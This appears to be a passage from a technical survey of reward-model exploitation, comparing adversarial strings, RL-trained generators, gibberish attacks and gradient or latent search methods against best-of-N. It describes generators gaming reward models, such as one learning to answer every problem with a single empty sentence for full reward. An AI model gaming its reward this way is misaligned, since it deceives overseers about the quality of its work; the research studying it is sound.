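| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
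| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

For the smallest model, adding 100 tokens raised wrong solutions close to the maximum score of 1, and most of the effect carried over to new problems. The strings were mainly formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore". The gain depended on which tokens were added, since the average reward at the start of the 100-token run was only 0.11, less than half of what the solutions scored with nothing added.

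The high-reward region was also fairly wide. Tiwari and colleagues changed the tokens slightly and measured how much reward remained. By this measure, the volume around the optimized string was 2.2 times that around random tokens. Wide regions help a gradient search because it can overshoot a little and still score well.

The larger Skywork model's score rose only slightly, and the Qwen model's score fell. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the Qwen score fell because they take a solution's reward to be the lowest score among its steps, so raising one step's score doesn't help if another step's score drops. However, these results do not show that the larger models are free of such exploits. A string that lowers the score is worse than no string, so the search failed to find a good one. The test also used only eight solutions and one optimizer, which is a small basis for a claim about robustness.

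The experiment closely compares discrete and continuous search only once, on the smallest Skywork model. Optimizing a single real token raised the average reward by about 0.05, while optimizing a single free vector raised it substantially. Both searches used gradients on the same reward model, so the vector's greater freedom is the most likely explanation for the difference.

### Training a generator against the score

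Several of these studies use a version of reinforcement learning in which the generator writes a group of responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training updates the generator's weights to make the above-average responses more probable. This method requires gradients of the generator's probabilities, but only scores from the reward model.

Training a generator against a reward model can produce exploits without anyone planning an attack. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The generator learned to keep apologizing, and training collapsed.

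Tiwari and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on AIME 2024 problems, using only a process reward model's scores. With the smallest Skywork reward model, reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. With the Qwen reward model, reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The generator had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step". That sentence contains no mistake, so there was no wrong step for the reward model to penalize.

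Reinforcement learning beat the Qwen reward model, which had resisted the strings chosen by gradient search. But the gradient search had to leave the flawed solution in place, while the generator trained with reinforcement learning could discard it, so the changes a search is allowed to make can matter more than its access to gradients.

Tiwari and colleagues tested where the Skywork gains came from by having another model reword the trained generator's answers to AIME 2025 problems without changing their mathematical content. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it, and 0.472 after rewording. Rewording therefore removed 43% of the gain, which they attribute to style. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the reward by only about 0.02 on the larger Skywork model, so the loss is probably not a side effect of rewording. The other 57% isn't necessarily real improvement, because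 accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero.

### Gibberish, and exploits that stay readable

In these examples, the generator still writes recognizable language. Zhang and colleagues removed that restriction by garbling the attacker's output before the reward model scored it. One setting used the vocabulary shuffle described earlier, and in the other the garbling came from a mismatch between the attacker's vocabulary and the reward model's. On Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the shuffled text averaged +43.78 and the mismatched text +33.64, compared with +17.48 for GPT-5. Every shuffled response and 97.6% of the mismatched ones beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

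A related reward model built on Qwen3-8B was also vulnerable, though less so. It scored GPT-5 answers at +8.12 on average and random tokens at −7.94, but scored the two kinds of gibberish at +16.86 and +14.81. The weakness is not unique to one reward model, although both come from the same developer and series.

Some strings of real tokens are therefore extreme off-distribution exploits, and a search can find them using only the reward model's scores, without its gradients or activations.

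Like the random tokens, the shuffled text scored badly until a search optimized it. Before training, the shuffled text averaged −18.15, and only nine of 800 responses beat the GPT-5 answer. Random sampling would have had practically no chance of finding the exploits. For the Llama-based reward model, the highest of eight random sequences averaged −2.33, about 1.1 points above the overall mean of −3.42. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, their standard deviation is about 0.8, and the average GPT-5 score is about 27 standard deviations above the random mean.

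The high scores also depended on the whole sequence. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the responses from the vocabulary-mismatch attack, the average score was below the GPT-5 average at every length up to 1,792 tokens. The final 256 tokens raised it from about +7 to above +30. A search that built responses in segments and kept the best partial one would probably have discarded these responses before they were complete.

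The experiment is weaker evidence about how soon ordinary training would reach such text. The garbling put every response far from normal language before the first update, and Zhang and colleagues also switched off the KL penalty. Their result shows that the exploits exist and can be found from scores alone, but a generator that starts from readable text may well find readable exploits first.

Bukharin and colleagues introduced Adv-RM in 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, it trains an attacker to write responses that score highly with the target reward model but on which other reward models disagree. Adv-RM treats this disagreement as the sign of an exploit. The exploits remain readable because the attacker writes in natural language.

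This makes Adv-RM closer to a test of normal use, where a generator produces text for people. However, it needs at least two reward evaluations per response, one from the target model and one from another. It can also miss errors that all the reward models share, such as a preference for long answers. The gibberish attack needs no second reward model because anyone can recognize its outputs as bad.

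### Traces in the hidden states

An exploit made of ordinary tokens still passes through the generator's hidden states and may leave a recognizable pattern there. Huang and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts from a dialogue dataset. For each prompt, they sorted responses from reinforcement learning by hand into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones. They then ran the responses through LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, averaged the last layer's hidden states over the tokens, and measured the cosine similarity between responses, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

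The average similarity was 0.67 among the exploiting responses and 0.75 among the normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. Exploits therefore differed internally from normal responses and partly resembled one another. This fits Yu and colleagues' penalty, which uses the reward model's hidden states to detect unfamiliar responses.

The comparison cannot show whether the hidden states caused the high rewards. Responses full of apologies share many words, so their hidden states would probably be similar whatever rewards they received. The people who sorted the responses also chose them for visible signs of exploitation. A similarity of 0.45 also does not show how rarely the base model produces such states, and that rarity is what separated sampling from gradient ascent in the two-number example.

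Huang and colleagues' method, R2M, feeds the hidden states to the reward model and keeps updating part of that model during training. It raised LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's win rate on a chat benchmark that corrects for length to 34.5%, from 28.4% with standard reinforcement learning. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%. The states evidently carried useful information, although a higher win rate is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

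### Reward evaluations and compute

The search budgets below are taken or estimated from the papers' settings. Finding the gradient-chosen string took about 8,000 evaluations if each of the 1,000 iterations scored all eight solutions. Zhang and colleagues scored 512 responses at each training step, so one pass through their 10,000 prompts takes about 80,000 evaluations. A complete attack may have used more or fewer evaluations.

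| Search | Reward evaluations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-512 (Yu and colleagues) | 512 per prompt | GSM8K accuracy 7.7 points below its peak |
| Gradient-chosen string of 100 tokens (Tiwari and colleagues) | About 8,000, with gradients | Reward on flawed solutions up from 0.237 to 0.954 |
| Reinforcement learning on garbled text (Zhang and colleagues) | About 80,000 per pass | Average reward up from −18.15 to +43.78 |
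| Standard reinforcement learning for dialogue (Huang and colleagues) | 51,200 | Budget of an ordinary training run |

Best-of-N uses the least compute for a single prompt, but it must repeat its search for every new one. The optimized string worked on new problems without further search, and a trained attacker can answer any number of prompts. At these budgets, the string takes less total compute than best-of-512 for 16 or more prompts, and one pass of the gibberish attack breaks even with best-of-512 at about 157. Best-of-512 found wrong answers that looked reasonable, while the gibberish attack found text that nobody would mistake for an answer.

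The ranking changes again when the methods are compared by compute. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, the gradient search used the equivalent of about 24,000 forward passes through the reward model, and it generated no text beyond the string. The gibberish attack generated up to 2,048 tokens for every response, or as many as 164 million tokens per pass. Standard reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues sampled a million responses in their summarization runs, though each was at most 50 tokens long.

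The order is different when we measure KL divergence. Best-of-512 moves the policy at most 5.24 nats from the base model. None of these studies reports the figure for an optimized string, but the sequence that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso found using gradients added about ten nats per token. At that rate, always including a fixed 100-token string would add about 1,000 nats. A string of common connecting words might add much less.

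Sampling can raise the proxy reward with close to the smallest possible departure from the base model, measured by KL divergence. Khalaf and colleagues studied Best-of-Poisson, a version of best-of-N that draws the number of samples at random. When they measured proxy reward as a percentile among the base model's responses, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence was within 0.007 nats of the minimum for the same average reward. That minimum also applies to a latent search that decodes into text, so such a search can't reach the same average percentile with noticeably less KL divergence, though it could get there in fewer evaluations.

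## Does optimizing next-token scores by gradient exploit the reward more than best-of-N?

Yuan and colleagues found that their gradient search over logits produced higher rewards and usually better answers than best-of-64. When Lin and Zhang retested the method, its answers were often worse than the generator's ordinary ones. The search may have exploited the reward model or just produced broken text, and neither paper has the measurements needed to tell which. Related methods that keep more of the generator's own writing show little sign of exploitation, but their developers ran them for only a few steps at a time.

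### How SEA searches

The method is called Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA). Its target is the base model's distribution, reweighted toward high rewards:

π*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp( α r(x, y) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the base model writes response y to prompt x, and α sets the weight on the reward. This distribution maximizes average reward minus 1/α times the KL divergence from the base model, measured in nats. Kanai and colleagues note that best-of-N also optimizes this trade-off asymptotically. If both methods reached this optimum, they would exploit the reward model equally at the same KL divergence, so any difference must come from how they approximate it.

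The energy of a response is

E(x, y) = −( log π(y | x) + α r(x, y) )

and SEA looks for responses with low energy. (The signs in the paper's own formulas are inconsistent, but this version matches the method's aim.) For Llama-3.2-1B, Yuan and colleagues set α to 10, so one point of reward makes up for ten nats of log-probability. Suppose an ordinary answer has a reward of 3 and a log-probability of −20, and an odd one has a reward of 4 and a log-probability of −28. The base model writes the odd answer about 3,000 times less often, but its energy is −12 against −10, so the target distribution prefers it by a factor of about seven. The reference term, log π(y | x), therefore restrains the search only loosely at this setting.

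The search adjusts all the logits of an ordinary response together. For 50 tokens from a Llama 3 model, whose vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, that makes 6.4 million numbers. Each update is

z ← z − η ∇E(z) + noise

This is Langevin dynamics. The gradient lowers the energy, and the noise keeps the search moving among good responses instead of settling on one. With small steps, correctly scaled noise and enough time, the samples follow the target distribution. SEA typically stops before that point, after a fixed number of updates, and its Adam optimizer rescales each step, so its final logits are not guaranteed to follow the target.

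The approach comes from *COLD Decoding* (2022), which applied Langevin updates to soft sequences to make the text meet constraints, such as containing certain words. SEA replaces the constraints with a reward model.

*∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026) proves that Langevin updates on this kind of objective sample from the target if the models accept any continuous input, not just real tokens. But a reward model's scores for such inputs are unreliable, so the theorem doesn't address the main worry about latent search. SEA handles this with the straight-through estimator, though its paper also describes soft inputs.

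Two further steps keep the output readable. First, a top-k mask limits each position to the k tokens most likely under the base model, both during the search and when the program turns logits into text. The value of k was 10 for safety and truthfulness tasks and 1,000 for mathematics. Second, the base model rewrites the result, with instructions to remove repetition and complete unfinished sentences while keeping the meaning. One version of the rewriting prompt includes the original question.

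### SEA against best-of-N

The math tests used 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The generator was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the reward model had three billion parameters.

| Method | GSM8K reward | GSM8K accuracy | MATH reward | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | −1.44 | 32% | 6.19 | 27.5% |
| Best-of-8 | −1.22 | 42.5% | 4.84 | 19.5% |
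| Best-of-32 | 0.47 | 46% | 6.49 | 15.5% |
| Best-of-64 | 1.78 | 57% | 7.41 | 16% |
| SEA | 7.28 | 58% | 10.83 | 32% |

On MATH, best-of-N, rather than SEA, seems to exploit the reward model. Best-of-64 got higher reward than the untouched model but solved far fewer problems, while SEA got higher reward and solved more problems than the untouched model.

However, best-of-8 has a lower reward than the untouched model, which can't happen on average if both draw from the same distribution. The two were probably decoded differently, for instance at different temperatures, and this may explain much of the lost accuracy. From best-of-8 to best-of-64, the reward rose by 2.57 and correct answers fell from 39 to 32. That drop could be chance, and so could SEA's lead over the untouched model, 64 correct answers to 55.

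The GSM8K results are a better hint that SEA exploits the reward. SEA's reward was 5.5 points higher than best-of-64's, but it solved only two more of the 200 problems. Some of the extra reward may reflect clearer explanations, which accuracy doesn't measure.

On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the gains look much more real. With a 1-billion-parameter base model, best-of-64 raised the reward from −12.42 to −7.16 and lowered the share of harmful responses from 66% to 44%. SEA raised the reward to −5.61 and lowered the harmful share to 5.6%. A separate classifier judged the harm, so SEA's improvement did not come merely from exploiting its own reward model. But a harm classifier will also pass harmless nonsense, so safety scores are a poor test of whether the text still makes sense.

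With ten updates per chain, SEA was also faster than best-of-64. Using an 8-billion-parameter generator on two A100 GPUs, best-of-64 took 7.32 seconds per prompt and left 8.85% of responses harmful. One SEA chain took 4.71 seconds and left 6.73% harmful, while four parallel chains took 5.82 seconds and left 4.04% harmful. Extending the four chains to fifty updates increased the time to 9.22 seconds and removed only one more harmful response out of 520.

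### Removing parts of SEA

Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of SEA one at a time, using the 1-billion-parameter base model. TruthfulQA tests whether answers repeat common misconceptions.

| Version | AdvBench reward | Harmful | TruthfulQA reward | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | −12.42 | 66.0% | −6.14 | 59% |
| Full SEA | −5.61 | 5.6% | −3.64 | 78% |
| No reward term | −7.26 | 19.6% | −4.02 | 70% |
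| No reference term | −6.46 | 12.7% | −3.87 | 71% |
| No noise | −5.73 | 6.7% | −4.01 | 75% |

Without the reward gradient, SEA still achieved 76% of its reward gain on AdvBench and 85% on TruthfulQA. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the random walk, which explores many responses. Choosing among the four chains can't be the main reason, because a single chain without the reward term kept 75% of its gain on AdvBench. The rewrite could also contribute, since a model asked to rewrite a harmful answer may tone it down regardless of the search. The ablation doesn't test this, because it has no version without the rewrite and no version that rewrites an ordinary response.

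Removing the reference term lowered the final reward and made the responses more harmful. This is more surprising, because the term holds the search back, so removing it should let the reward climb higher. If the search had found exploits in real text, the reward would have risen as quality fell. More likely, the logits drifted to values that no longer decoded into good text, so the reward was lost in decoding. The Gaussian example suggested that the reference term should keep a search in familiar regions, but here it may have helped mainly by keeping the text coherent.

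One of the paper's sample answers shows that errors can get through even with every part in place. Asked what CERN did in 2012, best-of-64 gave one correct sentence about the Higgs boson. SEA gave four sentences, which misnamed the organization and described the boson as "predicted but the Standard Model". Yuan and colleagues present SEA's answer as the richer one. A reward model that favors detail might also score it higher, in which case the extra sentences would be padding, a mild and ordinary exploit.

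### The reward-hacking test

Yuan and colleagues checked for reward hacking by comparing win rates from three language-model judges and KL divergence from the base model.

| Method | KL in nats | GPT-4o | Qwen-Max | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 1.20 | 70.69% | 66.15% | 73.45% |
| Best-of-128 | 3.86 | 74.62% | 70.96% | 75.77% |
| Best-of-256 | 4.55 | 74.81% | 71.15% | 75.58% |
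| SEA | 3.91 | 90.45% | 91.31% | 93.21% |

The SEA paper concludes that SEA hacks the reward no more severely than best-of-N, because SEA has a much higher win rate than best-of-128 at about the same KL divergence.

The KL figures for SEA and best-of-N may not be comparable. The best-of-N figures equal log N − (N − 1)/N to two decimal places, so they refer to whole responses. The paper also plots SEA's divergence at each token position. In the last iteration, it is around 5 nats at most positions and close to 8 near the end, which adds up to roughly 250 nats over 50 tokens. If SEA's figure of 3.91 is an average per token, SEA moved much further from the base model than best-of-128 did.

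The size of SEA's lead is another reason to doubt the match. The response that best-of-128 picks is on average at the 99.2nd percentile of the base model's responses by proxy reward, and no method can do noticeably better at that KL divergence, so SEA's 16-point lead can't come from finding higher-ranked responses within the same budget. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that well-tuned best-of-N is optimal for win rate under mild conditions on the base and reward models. SEA could still do better on one benchmark, but such a large lead at equal KL would be surprising. SEA may have moved further from the base model than the table suggests, or the rewrite may have improved its answers.

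This is also a weak test of overoptimization. Best-of-N's win rates barely dropped anywhere, even at 256 samples, so there was little reward hacking for SEA to avoid. The results for SEA also cover only one setting. We would need its win rate and reward after 10, 50 and 500 updates to tell whether it overoptimizes.

### Exploits or broken text?

Lin and Zhang re-tested SEA with two pairs of models, each made up of a generator and a reward model. The models in one pair have 8 billion parameters, and those in the other have 3 billion. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded when the response began with "Sure, I can help with that." They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate helpfulness out of 10 on HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset, and measured accuracy on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro. Their own method, GGRO, is in the last row. Each cell gives the 8B result, then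 the 3B result.

| Method | Attacks that succeed | Helpfulness | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 54.0% / 67.8% | 8.03 / 7.66 | 84.0% / 80.0% | 44.1% / 39.5% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% / 65.9% | 8.67 / 8.11 | 92.8% / 86.0% | 52.5% / 44.2% |
| SEA | 42.2% / 64.1% | 7.34 / 6.89 | 87.8% / 76.0% | 49.9% / 30.7% |
| GGRO | 26.2% / 59.4% | 8.75 / 8.11 | 94.3% / 86.0% | 54.0% / 44.6% |

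SEA made both generators less helpful. It improved the larger model's accuracy, though by less than best-of-64 did, and lowered the smaller model's MMLU-Pro score by almost nine points. Lin and Zhang attribute the losses to incoherent text. They think that directly changing logits breaks sentences, and that the base model's ability limits how well the rewrite can repair them.

They don't report SEA's proxy reward, so we can't tell from the table whether these bad answers scored well. It would help to have the reward for each response's final logits, the text decoded from them, and the rewritten text. If the logits scored high but the decoded text didn't, the search would have exploited soft inputs. If the decoded text still scored high while the answer got worse, the exploit would be in the text. If all three scores were low, the optimizer would have failed to raise the reward.

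The results favor broken text as the explanation. SEA lowered the attack success rate on both models while making them less helpful, as we would expect if some of its responses made little sense. It also did more damage to the generator that was less able to repair a garbled draft. The weaker reward model could also explain that damage, but best-of-64 used the same one and gained almost five points on MMLU-Pro. Yuan and colleagues also used it when they found that SEA helped on mathematics, so a flaw in the reward model can't fully explain the results. Wang and colleagues independently describe whole-sequence optimization as "notoriously unstable" and prone to broken sequences.

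Still, both of SEA's safeguards make exploits harder to see. With k = 10, the mask rules out more than 99.9% of the vocabulary at every position, including nearly all the tokens that a gibberish attack would need. The rewrite may then remove exploits that survive the mask, as rewording removed 43% of the reward gain in the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues. When the prompt includes the question, the base model can even answer afresh without using the draft. The published results come from a heavily constrained search followed by an edit, so they are little evidence of what the gradient would do to the logits alone.

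### Reward gradients under an independent judge

*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) reports both the proxy reward and an outside judge's score. The experiments use diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. Before each step, the method updates the logits of the remaining blanks along the reward's gradient.

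The EntRGi paper compares soft mixtures and the straight-through estimator, which both become less reliable as the generator grows less certain, with EntRGi, a blend of the two. EntRGi gives the sampled token a weight of H / log K, where H is the entropy of the generator's prediction at that position and K is the vocabulary size. The input is therefore mostly the sampled token when the generator is unsure and mostly the soft mixture when it is confident, at which point the mixture is close to a real token.

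The next table gives the best proxy reward among four responses, followed by a 1-to-5 score from LMUnit, a separate 72-billion-parameter judge.

| Method | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 2.99 / 4.15 | 1.65 / 3.91 | 5.11 / 4.02 |
| Soft mixtures | 3.95 / 4.22 | 2.30 / 3.97 | 5.45 / 4.02 |
| Straight-through | 3.62 / 4.22 | 1.87 / 3.93 | 5.11 / 4.00 |
| EntRGi | 3.91 / 4.25 | 2.44 / 3.98 | 5.70 / 4.04 |

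The judge's score mostly rose with the reward, so the gradient usually found real, if small, improvements. Only soft mixtures on RM-Bench raised the reward without raising the judge's score. The rewards were measured on the finished text, so the gradients from soft inputs were useful even though the reward model had never trained on such inputs.

However, the gradient methods used far more reward evaluations. Each response took 384 evaluations with gradients, from three updates before each of 128 steps, while best-of-4 scored each response once. In a speed test on 32 prompts, EntRGi with one update per step ran about as fast as best-of-4 and had no clear advantage in reward. Its best reward was lower than best-of-4's with a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model (1.77 against 1.89) and higher with a 1.7-billion-parameter one (2.64 against 2.49).

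Tejaswi and colleagues also varied the number of updates per step from one to five, and report that the judge's score "collapses" beyond four, which they take as a sign of overoptimization. Their numbers look more like the start of a plateau in quality than a collapse. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on RM-Bench, going from four updates to five lowered the judge's score from 4.14 to 4.05, with standard errors of 0.05. The proxy reward also fell, from 6.06 to 5.71, whereas in overoptimization it would keep rising. On RewardBench 2, the reward rose from 3.74 to 4.90 between one update and five, while the judge's score stayed at about 4.3.

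### Keeping one token at a time

Wang and colleagues avoid broken text by discarding most of what the gradient search produces. Their program optimizes the logits of a full draft for 20 steps, using the reward and the base model's log-probability, as SEA does. It then draws only the next token from the result and has the generator rewrite the rest. It accepts the new token only if the new continuation gets a higher reward than the old one.

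In one example, the gradient search fixed a real mistake. A man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The generator multiplied 80,000 by 1.5 and concluded that the man lost $10,000. The search changed the multiplication sign to a plus, then changed 120,000 to 200,000, and the generator reached the correct profit of $70,000.

The rate of accepted tokens gives a rare direct measure of how much the gradient helps to raise the reward. In a random sample of eight responses, on average 34% set a new reward record when they appear. With three generators, 60% to 71% of the gradient's proposals led to a higher reward than the current draft's. The comparison isn't exact, because the gradient's proposals change a draft partway through while random samples start from scratch, but the gradient-guided search clearly needed fewer full continuations to make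 progress.

The method also used about 26 times as many arithmetic operations as best-of-8 on 83 competition problems, though it took only 12% longer in a simulated run because gradient steps process all tokens in parallel. With Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 80.4%, compared with 77.8% for best-of-8. This gain is evidence against serious exploitation at this budget. Wang and colleagues don't plot accuracy against reward, so we can't tell whether accuracy falls as the reward rises further.

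### Choosing real tokens by gradient

In Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization (GGRO), Lin and Zhang insert real tokens where the generator is unsure, without optimizing any logits. The threshold for this uncertainty is usually an entropy of 1.5 or 2.0, and 1.5 nats corresponds to a choice among four or five equally likely tokens.

The first candidate for each segment is the generator's own greedy text up to the next unsure point. At the segment's first position, the reward's gradient has one entry, g_b, for each token b in the vocabulary. Replacing token a with token b should change the reward by about

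g_b − g_a

so the best replacement is the token with the largest g_b. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would pick the worst one.) The program tries up to eight candidates per segment in this way. Because the generator writes everything except the inserted tokens, the text mostly stays fluent.

One ablation nearly isolates the gradient's effect by sampling candidates from the generator while keeping the segments and the selection by reward. Without the gradient, 38% of attacks succeeded instead of 26%, and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 93.0% on ARC-Challenge and from 54.0% to 52.9% on MMLU-Pro, a difference of about two questions on each benchmark. In a separate comparison on 50 MMLU-Pro prompts, candidates produced with the gradient had higher rewards than sampled ones. The gradient therefore raised the reward faster per candidate without making the answers worse.

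Lin and Zhang then increased the compute for both methods on MMLU-Pro, from 2 to 48 samples for best-of-N and from 1 to 8 refinement steps for GGRO. Best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing, the usual pattern of overoptimization. GGRO's accuracy rose throughout, and its reward increased more moderately before leveling off. Within this range, best-of-N reached harmful exploits first.

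Lin and Zhang argue that GGRO resists hacking because it compares only a few candidates at a time and rarely meets the extreme scores where the reward model is least reliable. If so, the resistance comes as much from the light selection as from the gradient. They didn't plot the sampled-candidate version on the same axes, which would have shown whether it resists hacking equally well. They also didn't go beyond eight steps, so GGRO may also have a downturn with more steps.

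The eight-step limit applies to each segment, so a full response can take many more than eight steps. In a test on harmful requests, inserted tokens made up 6.3% of the text at a threshold of 2.0, the same threshold used for MMLU-Pro. At that rate, a 300-token answer would contain about 19 insertions and take at least 150 reward evaluations, most of them with a backward pass. Best-of-48 needs only 48 reward evaluations, but it has to generate 48 full responses. On a single GPU, GGRO took about six hours to answer 100 MMLU-Pro questions and best-of-64 took nearly 22, but GGRO was the slower of the two on the short HH-RLHF answers.

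## What happens when the hidden states themselves are optimized?

SEA searched over logits. A search can also optimize the hidden state one step earlier, just before the logits, or the hidden vectors in which some models do part of their reasoning. Published searches over hidden states have mostly produced modest but real improvements, and their clearest failures have been broken or endless text rather than bad answers with high rewards. Several optimize a learned estimate of the reward instead of the reward model itself, and that estimate can have its own exploits.

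### Random search over pre-logits

The random search over pre-logits by Kanai and colleagues, called adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits (AISP), uses no gradients, so it helps to separate the effect of the continuous space from the effect of the gradient. At each token position t, the noisy vectors v_t are centered on a vector u_t that starts at zero. After greedily decoding and scoring the 32 responses in a round, the program replaces u_t with a weighted average of the noisy vectors:

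u_t ← Σᵢ wᵢ v_tⁱ, where wᵢ ∝ exp( rᵢ / λ − ((1 − α) / σ²) Σ_t u_t · v_tⁱ )

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i and σ² is the variance of the noise. A smaller λ puts more weight on high-reward responses, and an α closer to 1 weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ = 0.3, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's weight by 28. After 32 rounds, AISP returns the best of all 1,024 responses.

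The proof that one round of AISP can become best-of-N assumes that λ approaches zero. In practice, a single round is best-of-N over noise-perturbed responses at any λ, because the program returns the highest-scoring response. Any advantage over ordinary best-of-N must therefore come from generating candidates with noise or from moving the center of that noise between rounds.

A control experiment drew 1,024 noisy responses without moving the center, using three generators, two datasets and two reward models. The noisy responses had a higher average reward than ordinary best-of-1024 in seven of the twelve settings and a lower one in five, so sampling in the continuous space was no better than sampling tokens. AISP, which does move the center, beat ordinary best-of-1024 in all twelve, so its advantage came from moving the center. A token search can also learn from one round to the next, for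 example by retraining the generator, so this advantage may not depend on a continuous space.

With Llama-3-8B as the generator, AISP trailed best-of-N in the early rounds and overtook it later. One likely reason for the slow start is that the noise changed only about 10% of the tokens early on, which left the candidates similar to one another. AISP led by 0.35 points of reward at 512 samples and by 0.99 at 1,024, but the overall scores differ too much between the two experiments for an exact comparison. Counting compute instead of evaluations hardly changes the results, because a round of 32 responses took AISP 7.75 seconds and best-of-32 took 7.68.

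### How much of AISP's extra reward is real?

Kanai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare AISP's responses with those of best-of-1024. The next table gives the results for UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model. SHP is a dataset of Reddit questions with pairs of answers. The last column gives the share of comparisons each method won, and the rest were ties.

| Dataset and generator | Reward, best-of-1024 | Reward, AISP | GPT-4 prefers AISP / best-of-1024 |
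|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Llama-3-8B | −2.38 | −1.39 | 51.3% / 42.0% |
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | −1.78 | −1.46 | 35.3% / 34.3% |
| SHP, Gemma3-4B | −3.43 | −2.39 | 53.0% / 41.3% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3-8B | −2.62 | −2.45 | 41.0% / 41.0% |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | −3.08 | −2.86 | 25.0% / 25.0% |
| HH-RLHF, Gemma3-4B | −2.60 | −2.18 | 44.0% / 36.7% |

GPT-4's preferences broadly follow the rewards. Where AISP's reward was more than 0.4 points higher, it won about 55% of the comparisons that were not ties. Where its lead was smaller, it won 50% or 51%. Some of the extra reward therefore seems to reflect real improvement.

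However, the improvement is small for the size of the reward gap. If UltraRM's scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer AISP's response 73% of the time given a lead of 0.99 on every prompt. For Llama-3-8B on SHP, AISP won by about 154 to 126 across three runs of 100 comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

The runs that searched against the other reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, give a better test because Kanai and colleagues scored the final responses with UltraRM, which the search had not used. AISP still beat best-of-1024 in all six settings, but its average lead on UltraRM was only 0.20, compared with 0.53 when it had searched against UltraRM. In both sets of runs, GPT-4 preferred AISP in 53% of the comparisons that were not ties. More than half of AISP's lead in the UltraRM runs may therefore be false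 reward, specific to the model it was optimizing against. The comparison is rough, because the two reward models may reward different qualities and best-of-1024 had also optimized the same scores as AISP.

AISP did no worse than best-of-1024 on tasks with checkable answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, AISP solved 41.4% and best-of-1024 solved 34.1%, a difference of twelve problems. On GSM8K, AISP got 67.5% right and best-of-1024 got 66.0%. Kanai and colleagues report these results only for a full search and don't include the rewards, so we can't tell whether accuracy had already peaked.

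AISP achieved this with almost no KL penalty. In theory, the penalty keeps responses near the original model and reduces reward hacking. But Kanai and colleagues chose α, which controls the penalty's strength, by picking the value that gave the highest reward on ten training prompts, and a weaker penalty usually gives a higher reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.999 to 0.99999, which leave at most a thousandth of the full penalty.

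The next table shows how far different settings moved Llama-3-8B on 100 SHP prompts. ARGS is a token search that adds the reward of each partial response to the logits before choosing the next token.

| Method | KL in nats | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| AISP, λ = 0.1, α = 0.9999 | 140.9 | −2.15 |
| AISP, λ = 0.3, α = 0.9999 (main setting) | 90.6 | −2.13 |
| AISP, λ = 1, α = 0.9999 | 19.3 | −2.12 |
| AISP, λ = 0.3, α = 0.99 | 18.9 | −2.75 |
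| AISP, λ = 10, α = 0.99 | 2.98 | −3.37 |
| ARGS | 78.8 | −5.11 |
| RE-Control | 0.172 | −9.30 |

Best-of-1024 has a KL divergence of at most 5.93 nats, and AISP's main setting had at least 15 times as much. Most of that divergence didn't raise the reward, which was the same at 19.3 nats as at 140.9. In the later rounds, AISP needed fewer reward evaluations than best-of-N to reach a given reward, but far more KL divergence. AISP's figures are for text sampled with the final average edit rather than the winning response it returns, so the actual divergence could be smaller or larger.

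A move of 90 nats left the text coherent. On SHP with Llama-3-8B, AISP's responses repeated themselves less than best-of-1024's and were about as similar to the prompt. A token search can also move far and gain little reward, as ARGS did on SHP with Vicuna-7B. Its text was almost unrelated to the prompt (a similarity of 0.07, compared with 0.66 for best-of-1024), and its reward was −11.97.

### The value function as a second proxy

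*Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM, 2020) was an early example of gradient ascent on hidden states. At each token, it nudged the generator's stored activations in the direction that made the desired topic or sentiment more likely under a simple model of that attribute.

RE-Control replaces the attribute model with a value function V, which estimates the reward of the finished response from the current state. *Pref-CTRL* sets out how it is trained. At the last token, the target is the reward model's score. At each earlier token, the target is the value function's own estimate one token later:

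V(s_T) → r(y), and V(s_t) → V(s_(t+1))

To generate text, RE-Control takes gradient steps on V at each token position and then samples the next token from the edited state.

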